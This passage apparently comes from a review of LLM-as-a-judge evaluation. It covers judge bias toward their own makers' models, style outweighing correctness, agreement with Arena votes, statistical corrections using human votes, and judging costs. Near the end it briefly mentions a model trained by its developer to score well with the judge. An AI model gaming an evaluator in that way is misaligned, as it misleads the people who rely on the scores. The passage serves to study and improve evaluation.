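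Li and colleagues looked for the bias in Arena-Hard-Auto's rankings. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, five OpenAI models ranked 0.6 places higher on average than they did with Arena's voters, and four Claude models ranked one place lower. With the judgments of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined, the OpenAI models ranked 0.4 places lower than with voters and the Claude models half a place higher. These shifts are small, and with nine models they could easily be due to chance. They also date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current judges. Using judges from more than one company is still a sensible precaution.

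WildBench's checklists are drafted with models from two companies, so no single model sets all the criteria. This only partly guards against bias, because GPT-4-Turbo alone scores how well each answer meets them. Lin and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and found that the ranking hardly changed, which is better evidence against a large bias.

### Style over correctness

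The most worrying result for automated judges is that their overall scores can track style more closely than correctness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions so that the judge rated each answer's correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, models' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness and only 0.114 with conciseness.

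A correlation this close to 1 doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the same judge gave all the ratings and its preference for an answer may have raised its style rating.

Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is stronger because they altered the top-scoring model's answers directly, in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the model's score |
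|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Most users would prefer a rude but correct answer to a polite but wrong one, at least for serious questions, so these penalties seem badly out of proportion. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one fact that the judge had to detect. The shortest versions may also have lost useful explanation. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, and a stronger judge would probably detect more of the errors.

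Checklists can help with this only if they include questions about accuracy. Lin and colleagues print six of the questions for the G20 essay, and none is about whether its facts are true. One is about whether the essay includes a significant amount of factual and empirical data, which an essay full of invented statistics could appear to do. WildBench's general instructions do list factual errors as a reason to give a 5 or 6, but the judge has to find those errors using its own knowledge.

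## How closely automated benchmarks agree with human votes

An LLM judge with these faults could still rank models correctly, because mistakes on individual answers can cancel out over hundreds of prompts. The main defence of log-based benchmarks is therefore that their rankings closely match Arena's. The WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto papers both reported correlations above 0.9 in 2024. In 2026, studies of stronger and more closely matched models found much lower correlations.

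### Measures of ranking agreement

Ranking agreement is how closely two evaluations order the same models. Researchers usually report one of three correlations, each of which runs from −1 to 1:

- Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. It is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other.
- Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.
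- Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both evaluations put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means that they agree on 90% of pairs.

Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. Spearman's correlation between the rankings is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8. Both figures look high, even though the tests rank different models first, and most people consult a leaderboard to find out which model is best.

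Li and colleagues objected that correlations also ignore uncertainty, since a benchmark can rank two models correctly even if its margins of error are too wide to show that they differ. They proposed two further measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark don't overlap. Agreement with confidence is an average score over model pairs. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either doesn't separate them.

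Across 20 models, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto had similar Spearman correlations with Arena, at 0.899 and 0.932. But MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto, and its agreement with confidence was 26.6%, compared with 90.9%.

These agreement figures can't be averages over all pairs of models, although Li and colleagues define them that way. Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs, and the rest would count as 0, so no benchmark could score above 85.8%. The published figures probably leave out the pairs that Arena couldn't separate. If so, they don't cover the most closely matched models, which are the hardest to choose between.

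### Agreement on single verdicts

Verdict agreement is how often two evaluators choose the same winner on the same prompt. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two evaluators chose independently. If there are two possible verdicts and both are equally common, p_e is 50%, and a kappa of 0.2 means 60% agreement.

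An automated judge can rank models exactly as voters do even if its kappa with them is zero. Suppose voters prefer A to B on 60 of 100 prompts. The judge also picks A on 60, but its choice on each prompt is independent of the voters'. The two would agree on about 52 prompts, as chance predicts, yet both rank A first by the same margin.

A judge can also agree with voters on most prompts and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose voters prefer A to B on 51 of 100 prompts, and the judge agrees with them on all but five, where it picks B instead of A. Kappa is 0.90, but the judge ranks B first because it prefers A on only 46 prompts. When two models are close, a few errors that all favour one model distort the ranking more than many errors that favour neither. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, in practice, raw verdicts from LLM judges can distort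 the order of models given by Arena votes.

### WildBench's correlations in 2024

Lin and colleagues compared WildBench with Arena's ratings for hard English prompts as of 20 May 2024. They calculated correlations for the 14 models that also had scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, and separately for the top six, because they expected future models to compete with the best ones. The intervals in the table are our own calculations from their figures.

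| | Pearson, top 6 models | 95% interval for the top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.909 | 0.37 to 0.99 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.29 to 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.865 | 0.18 to 0.99 | 0.952 | 0.960 |

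The intervals come from statistician Ronald Fisher's method, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For n models, z has a margin of error of about 1.96/√(n − 3), which is 1.13 for six models. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation of 0.909 becomes a z of 1.52, so the interval for z runs from 0.39 to 2.65. Converting those limits back gives correlations of 0.37 and 0.99.

WB-Reward's interval lies almost entirely within that range, so these six models provide very little evidence that WildBench tracks human votes better than Arena-Hard-Auto does. A paired test could detect a smaller difference than a comparison of intervals can, because both correlations use the same models and the same Arena scores. But the result also depends heavily on which models count as the top six. Llama 3 8B was sixth with an Arena score of 1144, and Qwen1.5 72B was seventh with 1143. Replacing Llama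 3 8B with Qwen1.5 72B lowers WB-Reward's correlation from 0.98 to about 0.90 and Arena-Hard-Auto's from 0.91 to about 0.86, so about half of WB-Reward's lead depends on a one-point difference in Arena scores.

WB-Score's advantage also depends on which type of correlation is used. It beats Arena-Hard-Auto on both Pearson correlations, but across all 14 models, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval without length control both have higher Spearman correlations than WB-Score.

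Lin and colleagues credited WildBench's checklists with the rise from 0.905 to 0.925, but their main table gives 0.940 for WB-Score with checklists and 0.925 for Arena-Hard-Auto. They may have used different models for the checklist test or copied the wrong number. Either way, a change of 0.02 is too small to mean much with so few models.

### Arena-Hard-Auto's 98.6%

Li and colleagues tested Arena-Hard-Auto on 20 models, ranging from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4-Turbo. Compared with Arena's April 2024 ranking for all English prompts, the benchmark's ranking had 90.9% "agreement with confidence" and a Kendall's tau of 0.800. That tau means the benchmark put nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as voters did.

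Arena-Hard-Auto's better-known figure of 98.6% comes from comparisons with Arena's votes on hard English prompts only. With style control applied to both the votes and the judge's verdicts, agreement with confidence and Spearman's correlation were both 98.6%. Without style control on either, they were 98.6% and 96.7%. With style control on the votes alone, they were 94.4% and 94.9%. Restricting the comparison is reasonable because a test of hard prompts should agree best with votes on hard prompts, but 98.6% overstates how well the benchmark predicts the ranking for English prompts in general.

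The choice of judge made a much bigger difference. On the same prompts and models, Spearman's correlation with Arena was 0.952 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, 0.932 with GPT-4-Turbo, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 0.965. Someone who runs the same prompts with a different judge, such as a cheaper one, therefore can't assume that a published correlation still holds.

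### Lower agreement in 2026

Lushtaku and colleagues used JudgeArena to test judges on newer models. They took the 20 models with the most battles in Arena's July 2025 data and sampled 100 English prompts. Nine of their ten judge setups used general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several sizes of Qwen3.5, and had Spearman correlations between 0.67 and 0.78. The tenth used a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge and had a correlation of 0.48.

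The correlations had very wide intervals, and even the highest, 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3.2, had an interval from 0.47 to 0.92. The differences in correlation between judges are therefore mostly noise, and the smallest Qwen3.5 judge had a higher Spearman correlation than the largest. Kappa had much narrower intervals and rose with judge size, from 0.12 for the smallest Qwen3.5 judge to 0.15 for the largest. Kappa is the better measure for choosing a judge from a small sample because it uses every battle, while a ranking of 20 models provides only 20 data points.

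The highest kappa between an LLM judge and the original voters was 0.17, which corresponds to about 58% agreement if the two verdicts are equally common. Lushtaku and colleagues also judged 200 English and French prompts themselves, and their kappa with the voters was 0.2. They write that the LLM judges outperform this figure, but none in their table does. The best LLM judges agreed with the voters almost as well as the researchers did, though agreement was low in both cases.

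People can agree much more closely on other tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between human annotators on one grading task, with three annotators for each of 1,994 items. The low figures on Arena prompts probably reflect people's differing tastes in chatbot answers.

A judge could exceed a kappa of 0.2, however, because one that always picked the answer most voters prefer could agree with individual voters more often than they agree with one another. If two typical voters have a kappa of 0.2, the best possible judge would have a kappa of about 0.45 if voters split in the same proportion on every prompt, but only 0.2 if they all agreed on some prompts and split evenly on the rest. Current judges may therefore have considerable room to improve.

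A larger study, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), found similar ranking agreement. It ran 22 models on the 750 prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto, used each model in turn as the baseline, and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's text leaderboard from September 2025. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 and averaged 0.48. It was between 0.43 and 0.54 for 18 of the 22 baselines.

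A tau of 0.48 means that the benchmark and voters ranked 74% of pairs in the same order, compared with 90% for the first version in 2024. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, it also corresponds to a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.67, close to JudgeArena's result.

### Why a middling baseline works better

The worst baseline in that study was OpenAI's o3, which was also the strongest model according to the judge. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts contributed almost nothing to the ranking, because two models' losses to o3 don't show which of them is better. A very weak baseline causes the same problem, because nearly every model beats it.

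Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, 51% with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, and 61% with o3 Mini. If the judge could only declare a win, a tie or a loss, and always ranked answers consistently, the share could not exceed half. A baseline exactly in the middle reaches that limit because two models picked at random fall on opposite sides of it about half the time. Arena-Hard-Auto can exceed the limit because its judge also distinguishes big wins from small ones.

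Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model in a pair is better on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline, and 1,372 with o3. Taking the size of each win into account reduces the total to 930 for a typical baseline, which is still more than the benchmark's 750.

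Middling baselines have the clearest advantage when results are compared with the same judge's ranking from comparisons of every pair of models. Kendall's tau with that ranking was 0.82 when o3 was the baseline and 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. The pattern is less clear when results are compared with human votes. o3 is still clearly the worst baseline, but Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.45, is close to average.

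The choice of baseline affected agreement with the human ranking about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised Kendall's tau with that ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst of the five judges to the best raised it by 0.18 when every pair was compared directly.

However, a poor baseline doesn't explain most of the disagreement with voters. Arena-Hard-Auto's second version already uses o3 Mini as the baseline for its hard prompts. O3 Mini was the most informative of the 22 baselines, but the ranking it produced had a tau of only 0.49 with the human ranking. Comparing every pair of models directly, without a baseline, gave a tau between 0.33 and 0.51, depending on the judge.

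### Why the correlations fell

Correlations are probably lower in the newer studies mainly because the models are closer in quality. Suppose a benchmark score is a model's Arena score plus an unrelated error, with both on the same scale. The ratio of variance in Arena scores to variance in errors is then r²/(1 − r²), which is 9.3 for a correlation r of 0.95. If another group of models has a third of the spread in Arena scores, the variance in those scores falls to a ninth and the ratio to 1.03. The correlation drops to 0.71, although the benchmark's errors are no larger.

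WildBench's data show this effect, which statisticians call range restriction. The 14 models had Arena scores from 980 to 1251. Among the six with scores from 1099 to 1158, the correlation was only about 0.73 for WB-Reward and 0.76 for Arena-Hard-Auto. The top six models in 2024 covered 107 points, while the first and hundredth models on Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November 2026 were only 87 points apart.

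High correlations are easy to obtain when the models differ widely in quality. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) used ten LLM judges to rank old Arena models, from GPT-4 down to Dolly and LLaMA-13B. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.970, and it rose to 0.996 when more reliable judges had more weight. Most people could tell GPT-4's answers from LLaMA-13B's, so this result shows little about how well LLM judges would rank today's leading models.

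Noise in the votes also matters more when models have similar scores. The models ranked 20th to 50th on Arena in November were close enough that a new set of votes would probably order them differently, so no benchmark could be expected to match that order.

Differences in prompts probably also affect how closely benchmarks agree with human votes. Lin and colleagues compared WildBench with Arena's hard English prompts, and Arena-Hard-Auto did best on the same comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared a benchmark of hard prompts and creative writing with the general text leaderboard, where many votes come from easier requests.

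A shortage of prompts isn't the main reason automated benchmarks disagree with human votes. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared every pair of models, increasing the number of prompts from 50 to 750 made the correlation with the human ranking more stable but hardly raised its average. More prompts reduce random error, but they don't correct a consistent difference between the judge's preferences and the voters'.

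An outdated judge model could also lower agreement, because a model from 2024 may miss differences between answers from much stronger models. This is a good reason to distrust old benchmark setups, but it doesn't explain JudgeArena's results. Its general-purpose judges were newer than the models they graded, and their correlations were still only about 0.7.

### Whether agreement with Arena shows validity

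Even a perfect correlation would show only that a benchmark predicts Arena's ranking. Voters often miss factual errors and tend to favour longer answers, and a judge with the same weaknesses would agree with them more closely than one that checked the facts. Across the 14 models in Lin and colleagues' data, average answer length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with Arena score.

Arena-Hard-Auto shares prompts with Arena, which could inflate its agreement with Arena's ranking. Wild-Hard-Auto uses WildChat's prompts instead and matched that ranking almost as closely, so the shared prompts are less of a concern.

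A more serious objection is that almost any test of general ability ranks a wide range of models in much the same order. *LiveBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark whose questions have objective answers, so it needs no LLM judge. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with Arena's, about the same as Arena-Hard-Auto's in WildBench's comparison. However, compared with LiveBench, Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Arena, possibly because people liked their style, and two GPT-4 models did much better on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a GPT-4 model was the usual judge.

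In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) present AlignEval, a benchmark that scores each model on how well its judgments of other models' answers match existing verdicts. It never grades a model's own answers to open-ended questions. Combined with IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model follows precise instructions, AlignEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Arena across 23 models. Liu and colleagues found that it matched or beat AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto at predicting Arena's ranking.

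AlignEval may be a useful and inexpensive predictor of human votes, but its success weakens the usual argument for log-based benchmarks. It can reach a correlation of 0.94 without anyone reading the answers a model writes, so a similar correlation for WildBench doesn't show that WildBench's judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

Psychologists and other social scientists deal with this problem by asking for two kinds of evidence. A test should agree with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different things (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both in the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same ability did. Sometimes a shared format or scoring method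 predicted agreement better than a shared subject.

Desai and colleagues point out that agreement with another benchmark proves little if nobody has validated that benchmark either. They left out tests that need human graders, so their results don't apply directly to Arena. But the WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto papers rely mainly on agreement with Arena's rankings. They would also need to show that their benchmarks predict human preferences better than an ordinary exam does, especially among models of similar ability.

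A user study by Suh and colleagues comes closer to such a test. They trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, each in conversation with a different simulated user. One simulator was a language model playing a user, and the other had been trained on real WildChat messages. They then compared the original model and the two trained versions on WildBench and in a study with 283 people, who chose between the models' answers while working on a piece of writing. On WildBench, a model won a task if a majority of three LLM judges found that it satisfied more checklist items.

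| Comparison | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-trained simulator against the original model | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| WildChat-trained simulator against role-playing simulator | 63.9% | 57.3% |
| Role-playing simulator against the original model | 55.4% | 50.6% |

In each comparison, the participants preferred the model that scored higher on WildBench. This agreement is encouraging because all three models were versions of one small model, but it is limited evidence. Two random rankings of three models would match one time in six, and the participants did only writing tasks. The differences also looked much larger on WildBench than in the participants' votes. In the last comparison, WildBench's interval of 52.7% to 58.1% indicated that training with the role-playing simulator had improved the model, while the participants' interval of 46.5% to 54.9% was consistent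 with no improvement.

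## Correcting automated judges with human votes

Collecting more verdicts from an LLM judge does not remove its bias toward a particular model. Evaluators can estimate that bias from a few hundred human votes on the same battles, then subtract it. The combined estimate needs fewer human votes than a ranking based on votes alone, although the reduction on Arena data has been modest.

### The corrected estimate

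Suppose an automated judge compares a new model with its rivals in 10,000 battles and picks it in 60% of them. Visitors also voted on a random sample of 500 of these battles. In that sample, the judge picked the new model 61% of the time and the visitors picked it 54% of the time. The judge overrates the model by about 7 points, so the best guess at its win rate with voters across all 10,000 battles is 60 − 7 = 53%.

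This is the basic estimator in prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues published in 2023:

corrected score = judge's average on all prompts + average of (human − judge) on the prompts with both

The judge's bias appears once in each term, with opposite signs, so it cancels on average however large it is. We can also write the sum as 54% + (60% − 61%), where 54% is the result from the votes alone. The difference in parentheses is a correction, because the judge's verdicts suggest that the 500 battles were slightly easier for the model than the rest. Statisticians call a measurement used in this way a control variate.

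If the judge is a poor guide to the votes, the adjustment adds more noise than it removes. Evaluators therefore multiply it by a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average on all prompts − judge's average on the prompts with votes)

With λ = 0.4, the example gives 53.6%. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human vote on the same battle. If judge verdicts are nearly free and vary as much as votes do, the best λ equals ρ, and both the variance and the number of votes needed fall to 1 − ρ² times their values with votes alone. At ρ = 0.4, this factor is 0.84, so 840 votes combined with the judge's verdicts are as precise as 1,000 votes alone. Without the weight (λ = 1), the same judge would give an estimate with 20% more variance than votes alone.

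| Correlation between judge and votes | Votes needed to match 1,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 971 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 840 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 25% |
| 0.71 | about 500 | about 50% |
| 0.9 | 190 | 81% |

These figures hold only if the judge has graded far more battles than people have. If it has graded only twice as many, the saving is half as large.

### Savings on Arena data

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Bradley-Terry scores. Its regression maximizes the fit to the human votes, plus the fit to the judge's verdicts on battles without votes, minus the fit to the judge's verdicts on battles with votes, so the judge's bias cancels as before.

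They tested this on about 16,000 Arena votes on 20 models, using only a few of the votes at a time along with GPT-4o mini's verdicts on all the battles. Matching the precision of the corrected scores with votes alone would have taken 20% to 25% more votes. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%, so an evaluator could get the same precision with 17% to 26% fewer votes. A useless judge does no harm, because the best λ is then zero and the method uses only the votes.

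The judges in JudgeArena's tests would save much less. Their best kappa with voters was 0.17. If the judge and the voters favour each side equally often, kappa equals the correlation, and the saving would be about 3%. The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and judge formats. JudgeArena's models were newer and close to each other in quality, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a current leaderboard.

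Disagreement between voters also limits how much a judge can reduce the number of human votes needed. If two people's votes on the same battle have a correlation of 0.2, even the best possible judge has a correlation of at most about 0.45 with individual votes, so it could reduce the number needed by no more than 20%. Boyeau and colleagues' best result is a little above 20%, so voters probably agreed somewhat more on their battles.

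### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a more general limit for cases where a trusted grader and the judge each mark answers as good or bad. It shows that if samples are random and there is no extra information about which prompts the judge gets wrong, no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimator above. It also shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the grader at least half the time but no more often than the tested model gives a good answer. Under those conditions, judge verdicts can at best halve the number of trusted grades needed.

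A judge with high agreement can still be of little use. For example, a strong model might give 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge might be right about 90% of them. If the judge passes 50 of the bad answers and rejects 50 of the good ones, half of its rejections are mistakes, its correlation with the grader is only 0.44, and the saving is 20%. The saving is largest, at 44%, if the judge catches all 100 bad answers and makes its 100 mistakes on good ones. This maximum approaches 50% as the model and the judge both approach perfection.

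Uncorrected verdicts can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some others. If the judge's answers serve as the key, every extra correct answer counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. Dorner and colleagues also calculate that a judge with 90% agreement can overrate or underrate a model by as much as 10 points. If two models are 2 points apart, an evaluator using only the judge's verdicts would need agreement above 99% on both to be sure of ranking them correctly.

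Measured savings mostly stayed below the limit of a factor of two. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert graders, the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, it stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain in every case. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this took the gain slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but the gain stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

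The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could in theory reduce the number of grades needed by a factor of four. Checking whether a program passes its tests is easier than writing the program, but predicting which of two poems a stranger will prefer may not be easier than writing a poem.

The theorem's assumption often fails on Arena, where a model's score is its win rate. An average model wins half its battles, and a judge that agrees with voters 58% of the time already exceeds that score. This makes little practical difference, because a judge would have to agree with voters on about 85% of evenly split battles to halve the votes needed, and current judges are far below that.

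### Scoring a model that has no votes

All these methods need some votes on the model being tested, and a model has none on the day of its release. The votes are needed because a judge's error may differ from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are compared, a correction may hold for one but not the other.

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) estimate the judge's error on a new model from its errors on older ones. For each older model, they compute the gap between its win rate with voters and the win rate the judge gave it, subtracting the second from the first. If the new model's gap is like a random draw from these gaps, adding roughly their 5th and 95th percentiles to the judge's win rate for the new model gives a 90% interval for its win rate with voters.

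They tested this on 280,737 Arena battles between 74 models. Each battle had a human vote and a prediction from a reward model, which Arena had trained to estimate the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Treating the predictions as votes produced 90% intervals that contained the true win rate for only 19% of models. The corrected intervals contained it for 91.8% of models and had a median width of 3.2 percentage points.

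For Bradley-Terry scores, the corrected intervals contained the correct score for 28 of the 30 newest models and had a median width of about 26 Arena points. These intervals are precise enough to tell whether a release belongs near the top of the leaderboard, but not to rank it among close rivals. The test was easier than real use because Tan and Zrnic held out one model at a time and estimated its error from all the others, including models released later.

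JudgeArena, by Lushtaku and colleagues, uses old battles to score a new model. It takes prompts from the voting data that LMArena released in July 2025, collects the new model's answers and has an LLM judge compare them with answers that older models gave on the site. A Bradley-Terry regression combines these verdicts with the human votes on the older models, which puts the new model on Arena's scale. The judge's verdicts enter the regression as probabilities, which gave more accurate scores than counting every preference as a full win.

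Lushtaku and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B judge 2,000 old battles between 20 models and found that the resulting scores differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points. They present the method as one for held-out models, but this test replaced the votes on all 20 models at once, so the error for a single new model could be smaller or larger. With so few battles per model, chance alone would probably produce an average error of 20 to 30 points, so judging more battles would reduce the error but not eliminate it.

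An error of 54 points is large on a leaderboard where 87 points separate first place from hundredth. It matters less for the small open models that JudgeArena also scored, which ranged from 357 points for EuroLLM 1.7B to 1,103 for Qwen3.5 9B. Even among these models, the 32-point gap between two versions of Olmo 3 7B is too small to trust. The published intervals account for the choice of battles but not for the judge's bias.

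### Tuning the judge on past votes

Evaluators can also use votes to improve the judge before it grades anything. The simplest way is to fit the curve that turns its scores into probabilities. JudgeArena's default curve has a fixed slope of 0.3, so a two-point lead means a 65% chance of winning. If voters preferred the higher-scoring answer only 58% of the time at that gap, the slope should be about 0.16. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

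P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score gap + b))

The slope, a, controls how much a given gap counts, and b accounts for a constant preference for the first or second answer. The evaluator has to check the curve on data not used to fit it. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fitted its curve on half of a test set and checked it on the other half. A fitted curve makes a judge less overconfident, but it doesn't change which answer has the higher score, so it can't correct a preference for one company's models.

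Peng and colleagues trained WildReward, an automated judge, on 186,000 WildChat responses that another model had labelled according to how the user reacted in the next message. On a test of human preferences, the larger version picked the preferred answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Ordinary chat logs can apparently replace most of the preference labels that such models usually need, but neither kind of training produced a judge that predicts people's choices well.

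Another approach is to search for the judge settings that agree best with past votes. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), by David Salinas, Omar Swelam and Frank Hutter, covers the choice of judge model, the prompt, the output format, the temperature (how random the judge's text is), whether the judge explains itself and whether it sees the answers in both orders. They scored each combination by its agreement with individual human verdicts, which takes far fewer prompts than measuring ranking correlation. JudgeArena uses the tuned setup as its default. With Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge, this setup had a kappa of 0.17 with voters and Arena-Hard-Auto's had 0.16, a difference well within the margin of error. The main benefit of the tuned setup was its price, which was less than half that of Arena-Hard-Auto's.

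Some corrections, such as removing the effect of answer length from a judge's verdicts, need no votes, but votes can help show whether they are worth making. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing a judge's bias helps only if the people whose preferences matter don't share it. On a set of machine-written summaries, human ratings rose with length, and correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so a length correction could make a judge worse at predicting their raw votes but better at predicting the style-controlled ranking.

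A model trained on votes can also predict a separate ranking for each prompt. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a neural network reads the prompt and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each chatbot. Someone with a math problem could then see which chatbots voters would probably prefer for it, and averaging the scores over all prompts gives an overall leaderboard. However, the usual confidence intervals aren't valid for scores from such a flexible model, and any bias in the network carries over into the ranking.

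Frauen and colleagues correct automated judgments with real votes, much as prediction-powered inference does. Their method, DMLRank, also handles ties and can rank models by average win rate instead of Bradley-Terry scores. It accounts for how likely each pair of models was to receive a vote on each kind of prompt, so the votes don't have to be a simple random sample. An evaluator with a limited budget can also use it to decide which votes to pay for.

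### When a calibration expires

A correction is reliable only while the judge's errors resemble those it made on the human-voted comparisons used to estimate the correction. New models are the most obvious threat to this. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems and tested them on stronger models' answers. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge model and training method. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, usually with little loss of accuracy on the older models' answers.

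New prompts were sometimes a bigger problem. The same judges did up to 10 points worse on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. These questions had objectively correct answers, so the figures may not apply to judges of human preference. But a judge trained on votes would face both kinds of change in Arena, which keeps receiving new prompts and models.

Tan and Zrnic show how to relax the assumption that a new model resembles the old ones. An evaluator can give more weight to the most similar old models, and the guarantee then weakens gradually as the new model differs more from them. Even when the assumption holds, a 90% interval is right for about 90% of new models overall, but it may be right less often for a particular kind of model. A model that writes in an unusual style, or that its developer has trained to score well with the judge, could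 easily be among the other 10%.

A calibration in one language may not work in another. Lushtaku and colleagues checked their judges in every language with at least 100 human-judged battles and found three languages in which the agreement with voters could have been due to chance. JudgeArena leaves those out by default and supports 33 others. A similar check would be sensible before using a judge on a new subject, such as law or medicine.

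The voters can also change. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their intervals may be wrong if the prompts with votes don't represent the prompts of interest, for example if programmers' votes are used to correct a judge that evaluates holiday plans. Voters' rising standards threaten pairwise verdicts less, but they would quickly make a judge calibrated to predict whether people find an answer acceptable out of date. The safest protection is to keep collecting a small random sample of votes on each new model and use it to re-estimate the judge's error.

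## Cost and repeatability

An LLM judge can grade a new model in minutes for a few dollars, while a vote-based ranking needs thousands of human votes. The low price also lets researchers rerun an automated benchmark on the same answers. When they do, the overall scores usually change much less than the individual verdicts.

### What one evaluation costs

Lin and colleagues priced a WB-Score run at $5 in 2024, or about half a cent per grade. WB-Reward costs three to four times as much because it uses three baseline models. Li and colleagues priced Arena-Hard-Auto at $20 per model, and MT-Bench and AlpacaEval at $10 each. Their table lists Arena's cost only as "Very High".

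Judging has since become much cheaper. The table shows the 2026 prices that Lushtaku and colleagues calculated for judges in JudgeArena, and each judge's agreement with Arena's voters.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Kappa with voters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.25 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.36 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | $0.43 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.44 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | $0.47 | 0.17 |
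| Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions | $1.14 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | $4.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | $4.16 | 0.15 |

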